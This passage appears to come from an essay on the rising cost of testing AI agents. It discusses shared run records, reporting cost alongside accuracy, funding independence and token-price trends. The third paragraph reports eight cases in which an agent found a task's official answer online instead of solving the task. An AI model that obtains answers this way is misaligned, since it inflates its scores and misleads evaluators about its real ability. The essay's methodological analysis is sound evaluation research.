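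One proposal for reducing the cost of testing is to share complete records of runs, so that different groups don't pay for the same test. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and Hugging Face promotes a common format called Every Eval Ever. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That looks too optimistic for agents, since using every result twice would halve the cost, and choosing tasks of middling difficulty already cuts it by at least half. Old records also can't replace runs of a new model.

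The records are more useful for improving accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 of their records for problems. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some failures may reflect the test more than the agent's ability. The records also revealed that one scaffold for τ-bench included examples from the test itself, which no one could have noticed from the final scores alone. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

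Publishing everything, including records of successful runs, gives later agents more answers to find online. The same search found eight cases in which an agent had come across a task's official answer online instead of working it out. Evaluators could share records privately with other researchers, or publish them only after retiring a task, but outsiders would then have to apply for access or wait.

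A second proposal is to report cost beside accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the price, and many buyers would choose the cheaper model if they saw both figures. Reporting cost also discourages developers from spending heavily to gain a point or two, though it doesn't make the test cheaper to run. Evaluators should report tokens as well as dollars so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change, as they did when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release.

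Outside funding would address the concern about independence most directly. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton University funded the leaderboard, and OpenAI provided free use of its models. Free use costs a developer less than it saves the evaluator, and could allow much larger token budgets. But a developer that can withdraw it after a bad result has some power over the evaluator. Developers would reduce that risk by committing to a fixed amount of free use before testing starts and offering it to several independent groups.

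### Whether costs can fall faster than tasks lengthen

Cheaper tokens may solve part of the problem. The price of using a model with a given ability falls so fast that an evaluator can soon repeat last year's tests for very little. Falling prices help less with testing each new model at the limit of its ability, because the tasks keep getting longer.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task at that limit grows about tenfold in a year. AISI finds that the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to the time a human would take, raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. For the cost of a run to stay constant, the price per token of the newest models would have to fall by 80% to 90% every year. The cut in o3's price was that large, but o3 was already on sale, and its successors could start at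 a higher price.

The number of tokens needed may grow faster with task length than AISI's fitted power law suggests. AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which imply a much steeper rise. However, newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones did. Neither estimate covers much beyond software and hacking.

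A test that relies on measured human times gets more expensive as tasks get longer, even if model use becomes free. Timing people on tasks that are ten times as long costs ten times as much, and cheaper tokens won't lower human wages.

The most convincing evidence of falling costs would be the full cost of measuring several successive frontier models to the same precision, such as a time horizon accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The evaluator would have to use enough tokens that the score stopped rising, and include the cost of new tasks, timing people on them, failed runs and reading transcripts. If that total fell while horizons kept doubling, costs would be falling faster than tasks were lengthening. A lower cost for the same tasks, or for runs stopped at the same low token limit, would not be enough to show this.

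AISI is also trying to use cheaper runs to forecast how a model would do with a high token budget. An evaluator could test such a method by publishing forecasts for a new model's performance at 50 million tokens, based on runs of 2.5 million, and then paying for the longer runs to check them. If the forecasts stayed accurate for several generations of models, evaluators could make expensive runs only occasionally. If they were accurate only for models similar to those used to develop the method, they would fail when a new model was much better than any before it, as short question sets do.
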